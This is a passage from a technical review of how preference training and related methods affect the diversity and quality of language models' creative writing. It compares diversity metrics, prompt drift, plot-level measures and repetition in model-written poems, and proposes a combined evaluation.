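On the ordinary distinct count, DGRPO doubled the original model's score and came close to the version of Creative Priming without the extra reward. It fell behind only when the two tests removed most of its responses. The quality test is strict: a story rated 89 is not counted if the original model averages 90 on that prompt. When Albalak and colleagues averaged the results over all possible pairs of thresholds, Creative Priming with the extra reward still came first, but its lead over DGRPO shrank from a factor of 3 to about 1.5. When they replaced the count of groups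 with the Vendi score, the lead was only about 10%. The ranking is fairly solid, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the measure used.

Primers also worked with models that took no part in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2.8 distinct responses out of 64 without primers and 28.5 with them, and its judged quality rose slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.8 to 18.4. Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several responses with their estimated probabilities and needs no training, raised Opus to 24.5, but fewer of those responses passed both tests than with primers (8.2 against 10.4). With the two methods combined, each of the four commercial models tested gave between 43 and 46 distinct responses. Jain and colleagues saw similar gains when they asked tuned models for different answers.

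### The claim that reinforcing success limits creativity

Albalak and colleagues attribute their results to what they call the creative paradox. When training makes a successful story more likely, the model writes similar stories more often, and they stop being new. Reinforcing successes should therefore improve creativity only up to a point. Creative Priming is meant to avoid this by reinforcing advice instead of stories.

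The argument is stronger for novelty than for diversity. A model that repeats its earlier stories isn't producing new ones. But training could reinforce 50 different stories equally, and a reader who asked for several would still get a varied set.

To test the claim, Albalak and colleagues trained DGRPO, with the extra reward, on larger groups of responses per prompt. In this table the two distances are multiplied by 100:

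| Group size | Distance from the original model | Distance from each other | Judged quality | Distinct | Novel, good and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 74.7 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 81.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

As the groups grew, the responses moved further from the original model's but closer to each other. The model increasingly shifted its output instead of spreading it, which is also a risk with deviation weights. This fits the paradox, but the extra reward favours that kind of shift and may itself be the cause. Albalak and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without it.

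The last column is weaker evidence. The score doubled when the group size rose from 16 to 32, then fell at 64, so the claimed limit rests on a single drop. There seems to have been only one training run per size, and the published confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between runs. The researchers also kept the other training settings fixed, and those settings may not suit a group eight times as large. Quality also fell to its lowest value at 64, so the model may have trained badly.

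Some of the paper's other results don't fit the paradox well. Every two epochs, Albalak and colleagues tested DARLING with the extra reward. Its count of novel, good and distinct responses rose from 1.2 after two epochs to 14.7 after six and 16.4 after ten, so reinforcing its own successes for longer helped a great deal before the gains levelled off. DGRPO and DARLING also wrote useful primers for the original Qwen, although both had been trained only to answer prompts, so they had evidently learnt something more general than which stories to repeat. The responses that passed both tests had about twice the Vendi score of those produced with an untrained primer model, though a lower score than those produced with the trained one.

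Creative Priming also reinforces past successes, by using them as primers. If the paradox is a general law, the primers should eventually become repetitive too, but the scaling experiment covers only DGRPO. Creative Priming also gets more data in the main comparison, with 64 responses per prompt (eight for each of eight primers) to DGRPO's eight. DGRPO's best run, which used groups of 32, scored 15.3, compared with 22.8 for Creative Priming.

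The evidence shows a trade-off in DGRPO between quality, distance from the original model and variety. Giving quality more weight in the reward didn't remove it. But the experiments don't establish a general limit on learning from success, and they didn't test diversified DPO, which trains a model on stories written by people instead of the model's own.

### Classifier errors, sampling and length

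On 100 pairs kept out of training, the NoveltyBench classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 70% to 86%. If the classifier made random errors in 21% of comparisons, ten poems on the same subject would form 2.1 groups on average instead of one, and ten poems on ten subjects would form 5.4 groups instead of ten. Its errors can't be that random, because base models score as high as 8.8. They probably occur mostly in close cases, such as two ghost stories with different endings. Close cases are common in fiction, so a difference of a few tenths between two story models' average scores means little without a human check.

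The reward model affects utility in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues converted its raw scores to the 1–10 scale using GPT-4's ratings of answers to MT-Bench, a general test for assistants. The reward model may undervalue a rough but original poem, and they did not check it separately on creative writing.

Scores also depend on the number of samples. Suppose a model writes about the ghost 90% of the time and about the bees 10% of the time. Ten samples would contain 1.65 subjects on average, and 64 samples would contain almost 2. The share of distinct responses would fall from about 17% to 3%, although the model is the same. Results from Samuel and colleagues, who took ten samples, therefore aren't comparable with those of Albalak and colleagues, who took 64. The two studies also differed in whether Qwen reasoned before answering. Zhang and colleagues describe a temperature of 1.0 as the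 best case for diversity, since most commercial services use lower temperatures or exclude unlikely tokens by default.

A model can make its answers look different by changing their form, including their length. With the extra reward, DGRPO's responses averaged 23 tokens, compared with 261 for the original Qwen, 141 for Creative Priming and 410 for DARLING. Asked to describe a time traveller's first impression of a new era, DGRPO wrote a single line about neon and advertisements, which the judge rated 93 out of 100. A one-line answer may be far from a paragraph in an embedding just because it is short, so some of DGRPO's distance from the original model may reflect brevity more than new ideas.

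This is less of a concern for ReDiPO. On the NoveltyBench prompts, Qwen's answers averaged 156 words after training, compared with 124 before, and Llama's length hardly changed. Samuel and colleagues give no such figures for diversified DPO. They stopped every answer at 512 tokens, but the Reddit stories used for training average about 650, so many answers may have been cut off before they reached the classifier.

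## What embedding scores miss in plot, poetic form and relevance to the prompt

Embedding distance shows that two stories differ, but not how. A set of stories can therefore get a high diversity score when the stories share a plot and differ only in subject, or when some have little to do with the prompt. There is some evidence of both problems in models trained for variety, but apparently no one has measured how often either occurs in diversified DPO.

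### Stories that leave the prompt

In the teleporter prompt described earlier, the machine sends your soul to the place where your body will be rebuilt, with some risk of demonic possession. Chung and colleagues published summaries of four stories by each of three models. Something takes over or follows a traveller in all four GPT-4o stories, and demons enter people's bodies in three of the four by the ordinary DPO model.

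Only one of the diversified DPO stories comes close to this, when a teleporter turns its passenger into a creature with talons and glowing red eyes. The couple eating eggs discuss accidents and medical care, not souls. In a third story, a man called Marty is adjusting to a new body on a family holiday in Maui, but there is no teleporter in the summary. In the fourth, souls appear only at the end, as something to sell.

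Another prompt reads "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", and allows the king to be metaphorical. The one-sentence summaries of ordinary DPO's four stories all mention a ruler or an heir, but two of the four summaries for diversified DPO mention neither. One of those two stories is about a couple sheltering from a storm, and the other is about a child who meets spirits while diving.

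These examples do not establish how often diversified DPO stories ignore their prompts, because they cover only eight stories from two prompts, and a short summary can omit a story's link to its prompt. The published openings for a third prompt, about dragons in space, mostly keep to the subject. To estimate the rate, a researcher could take one story for each of 200 prompts and ask readers whether each story uses its prompt's premise. If 40 did not, the true rate would probably lie between 15% and 26%.

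Drift matters because it raises the diversity score. Suppose four stories about the inherited house are all 0.3 apart, so their diversity is 0.30. Replacing one with a story about a bank robbery on Mars, at a distance of 0.8 from the others, raises diversity to 0.55. Replacing another with a second unrelated story, also 0.8 from the rest, raises it to 0.72.

Deviation weights could also encourage drift from the prompt. The reply that takes the most liberties with a prompt is likely to be far from the other replies, so it gets a large weight if it wins its pair. The reward model used to score quality might not penalise drift, because its training data paired every story with the prompt it was written for, and so included few clear examples of irrelevance. The human evaluation was not designed to find drift either. Judges were not asked about relevance, and Chung and colleagues had told Claude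 to begin each summary with the story's connection to the prompt.

### Different subjects, same plot

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits in fiction that its training method learnt to penalise. One is to build a society around something like toothpaste, bridge engineering or historical festivals, as an allegory for a single emotional lesson. A content embedding would probably place the toothpaste story far from the bridge story, even if the characters in both learn the same thing in the same way. Another habit is to continue for several paragraphs after the climax, repeating the story's themes and closing with a poetic line. The ending is a small part of the text, so every story in a set could end like this without much reducing the embedding distances between them.

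*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures two such patterns, emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls over a story) and types of opening. Both became less varied even after training with methods meant to preserve diversity. The preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the training methods, so the result is a reason to test diversified DPO for this problem but doesn't show that diversified DPO has it.

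If the explanation is right, deviation weights can help only with patterns that the embedding captures. Suppose two stories about the house differ only in that one ends in forgiveness and the other in a quarrel, and their embeddings are almost identical. The stories then get almost the same weight, so the weighting does not stop DPO from exaggerating a small majority's preference for forgiveness.

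To compare the plot arcs of two stories, a researcher could split each into five equal parts and have a language model rate the mood of each part from −1 to 1. A ghost story might score 0.2, −0.3, −0.8, −0.4 and 0.5, and a comedy about bees 0.4, −0.1, −0.5, −0.2 and 0.7. The correlation between these two sequences is above 0.99, because both stories reach their low point in the middle and end happily.

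Repeated openings can be easier to find. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) prints five stories by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about the only person who remembers yesterday. Four begin "I woke up to an eerie silence", and the fifth begins "I woke up to an empty city". The narrators' memories vary, from a sunburn and an argument to a storm that wrecked the city. Comparing the first few words of each story would catch this repetition, but it would miss five stories in which different people wake up in differently worded sentences. To catch those, a person or a model would have to label the type of opening.

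### Comparing stories as graphs of events

Sahu and colleagues also introduced a measure that compares what happens in stories. It represents each story as a graph whose nodes are characters, places, objects and events. Directed links show who does what to whom, what causes what and which event comes next. Labels such as "Character1" replace names, and paraphrases of the same event count as one event. The distance between two stories is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph:

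$$d(G_A,G_B)=\frac{\mathrm{GED}(G_A,G_B)}{\max(|G_A|,|G_B|)}$$

GED stands for graph edit distance, and $|G|$ is the number of nodes and links in a graph. Each edit adds, deletes or relabels one node or link. In one example, Alice wakes up, has breakfast and leaves. The graph has four nodes (Alice and three events), three links from Alice to the events and two links for the order of events, or nine elements in all. If Alice leaves before breakfast, both order links are deleted and two new ones are added. That takes four edits, so the distance is 4/9, or 0.44. The published value is 0.45.

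In practice, GPT-5-mini reads a set of stories and estimates all the distances in one step, without writing out the graphs. The estimates can be rough. For example, the graph for "The dog chased the cat" has three nodes and two links, so the two changes listed for "The cat chased the dog" should give 2/5, or 0.40, but the published value is 0.25.

This measure can detect a shared plot that an embedding misses. If a woman inherits a house, finds something living in it and decides to stay, the graph can be nearly the same whether she finds bees or a ghost. The measure ignores tone and prose, so a comedy and a tragedy with the same events would also have a distance near zero.

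Sahu and colleagues tested event-graph distance against an order they had constructed, not against human ratings. They used 100 pairs of stories at four levels of difference: the same story twice, a copy with half the words replaced by synonyms, a copy with the events in reverse order, and a story from another prompt. Event-graph distance correlated at 0.889 with this order, slightly better than cosine distance under a small embedding model, all-MiniLM, at 0.852. Cosine distance under a Qwen embedding reached 0.698. The test also counts a story from another prompt as the most diverse, so a measure can do well on it without distinguishing an inventive plot from an irrelevant one.

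As a further check, they had a language model write out the graphs and a program calculate the distances. Over 50 stories, the average distance differed from GPT-5-mini's direct estimate by only 0.012. But similar averages don't show that the two methods agree about individual pairs, and both depend on a language model's reading of the plot.

The paper's own training method, CreativeInstruct, teaches a tuned model to mark passages where it should write more like its base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sahu and colleagues compared it with CrPO, the method that weights DPO pairs by several creativity scores. GPT-5-mini rated relevance and coherence from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on human preferences rated the writing from 1 to 10:

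| Measure | Llama Instruct | CrPO | CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-graph distance | 0.366 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| Cosine distance, all-MiniLM | 0.309 | 0.350 | 0.458 |
| Cosine distance, Qwen embedding | 0.284 | 0.359 | 0.417 |
| Relevance | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.39 |
| Coherence | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| Writing quality | 5.93 | 6.09 | 6.65 |

CrPO's event-graph distance was 40% higher than Llama Instruct's, while its cosine distance was 13% or 26% higher, depending on the embedding. This suggests that its stories vary more in their events as well as their wording. But relevance fell by 0.9 points, and a story unrelated to the prompt will usually have an unusual event graph too. Sahu and colleagues don't report event-graph distance for the relevant stories alone, so some of the 40% may come from stories that drift from the prompt. The writing-quality score rose slightly, so such a score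 can rise despite a large loss of relevance.

CreativeInstruct had the same trade-off, as event-graph distance rose and relevance fell in all five models that Sahu and colleagues trained with it. The comparison includes no ordinary DPO model trained on CrPO's data, so it can't show whether the weights or the data caused CrPO's changes. It also can't replace a test of diversified DPO, which is trained on Reddit stories instead of creativity tests.

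The human evaluation compared only CreativeInstruct and Llama Instruct. For each of 50 new prompts, annotators saw five short stories from each model. They called CreativeInstruct's set more creative 70.3% of the time but more diverse only 57.4% of the time, and the diversity result was not statistically significant. In the automatic test, which used different prompts, CreativeInstruct's event-graph distance was 49% higher. Annotators may find a difference of that size hard to see. Their agreement about diversity was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.417 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

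### Counting only relevant stories

One way to stop drift from the prompt from inflating a diversity score is to count only the responses that pass a quality check. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) calls the result effective semantic diversity. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten stories. The base model's stories are all different, but only four answer the prompt. Nine of the tuned model's stories answer it, with six different plots among them. The base model has more raw diversity, but the tuned model gives the user more different stories that answer the prompt, six to four.

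Measured this way, every post-training method in that paper increased diversity relative to the base model. Preference-tuned models' high-quality responses were generally more repetitive than those of SFT models, but there were enough extra ones to more than make up for the repetition. So the verdict on preference tuning depends partly on whether failed responses count as variety. The same calculation would show how much of diversified DPO's gain over ordinary DPO remains once stories like Marty's holiday are left out.

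Developers can apply a similar rule during training. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward diversity only when a story's quality reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\mathrm{qual}} & \text{if } R_{\mathrm{qual}}<\tau\\ R_{\mathrm{qual}}+R_{\mathrm{div}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_{\mathrm{qual}}$ averages three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no comments from outside the story. Severely flawed stories get a fixed penalty instead. A story that fails only the prompt check scores 2/3, so the threshold excludes it only if $\tau$ is above 2/3. Developers who want to prevent drift from the prompt should make relevance a separate requirement. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a different threshold for each prompt, based on the quality of a frozen reference model's responses, and reports that this prevents irrelevant responses and switches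 of language.

Diversified DPO has no such threshold. A developer could add one by removing off-topic replies before computing the deviations. This would also stop those replies from raising the deviations of other stories. The threshold should be lenient, because a good story may use a prompt in an unexpected way.

### Evidence from poems

Ten poems on ten subjects would score as varied on a content embedding even if all ten had the same metre and rhyme scheme. No published study appears to measure variety in form, metre, rhyme and imagery before and after preference tuning, or to test diversified DPO or ORPO on poems. The story results can't replace such a study, because a model could vary its plots and still keep to one kind of stanza.

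There is good evidence that tuned models repeat themselves in poems. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.13 million poems from 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Some repetition was specific to one model family. The word "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of each Gemma 3 model's poems but in no more than 2% of any other model's. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about incarceration, an OLMo model began "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model "Cold steel walls confine".

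The rhyme analysis used a pronouncing dictionary to find rhyming words at the ends of lines no more than two lines apart. Each model produced between about 9,800 and 20,100 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of uses, compared with 25% in the human poems. Part of the gap may come from sample size, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger sample contains more rare words and pairs, so its top 1% includes more items. The human collection also had a different mix of forms and subjects.

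Repetition also varied with poetic form. When Matthews and Hamilton compared poems that one model had written in the same form on the same subject, haiku shared the most vocabulary on average and couplets the least. In a test that mixes forms, a change in the mix could therefore look like a change in the model.

Matthews and Hamilton tested 16 models that had all finished post-training, but did not test their base versions. They found that tuned models overuse certain words and rhymes, but their results don't show whether preference tuning caused this or whether deviation weighting would reduce it. Matthews and Hamilton also did not measure metre or whether a poem followed its form.

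*Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) looks at form more directly. In that study, ordinary model-written poems tended to reuse a few types of line ending within a poem, while human poems varied much more. Guidance about form made the endings more varied, though still less so than in the human poems. This suggests a model can vary its line endings when told to, but it doesn't show how training affects them.

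*Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) compares the lengths, rhyme patterns, vocabulary and meanings of generated poems with those of human ones, and checks for copied text. To see how training changes a model's poems, a researcher could apply these measures to its base, SFT, DPO and diversified DPO versions, and also compare stress patterns and recurring images. Most of the prompts should leave the form open, because if a prompt asks for a haiku, getting only haiku doesn't show that the model lacks variety.

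### A combined test

No single measure covers all these failures, so a test of diversified DPO needs several:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Relevance of each text to the prompt's premise | Variety that comes from ignoring the prompt |
| Completeness | Fragments that differ because they stop at different points |
| Content and style embeddings not used in training | Gains that appear only in the embedding that set the weights |
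| Event graphs and emotional arcs | One plot retold with different subjects |
| Opening types and repeated first words | Stories that all start the same way |
| Rhyme, metre, stanza form and images, for poems | One kind of poem on many subjects |
| Blind readers with full texts | Monotonous prose, mistakes that summaries hide, and differences too small to notice |

The most useful comparison is between diversified DPO and ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs, with the same sampling settings and a length limit that lets stories finish. A researcher could sample eight stories from each model for each of 200 held-out prompts, check them for relevance and completeness, and then measure diversity twice, once on all the stories and once on those that pass. If diversified DPO scores higher only when all the stories are included, its advantage comes from stories that fail the checks. The researcher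 should also report how many of each model's stories fail, because otherwise a model with two excellent, very different stories out of eight would look better than one with seven usable stories.

The language model that labels plots and openings needs its own check against human labels on a few hundred pairs, including some with the same plot but different subjects. Without those pairs, a model that only recognises subjects could appear accurate.

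People who did not develop the method should read the prompt and the full texts, without model names, and answer separate questions about plot, style and relevance. They should also rate one randomly chosen story from each set, since choosing the set with the best story favours a model whose quality varies widely. Two sets of four 500-word stories take about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so 50 prompts with three readers each would take about 42 hours in total.
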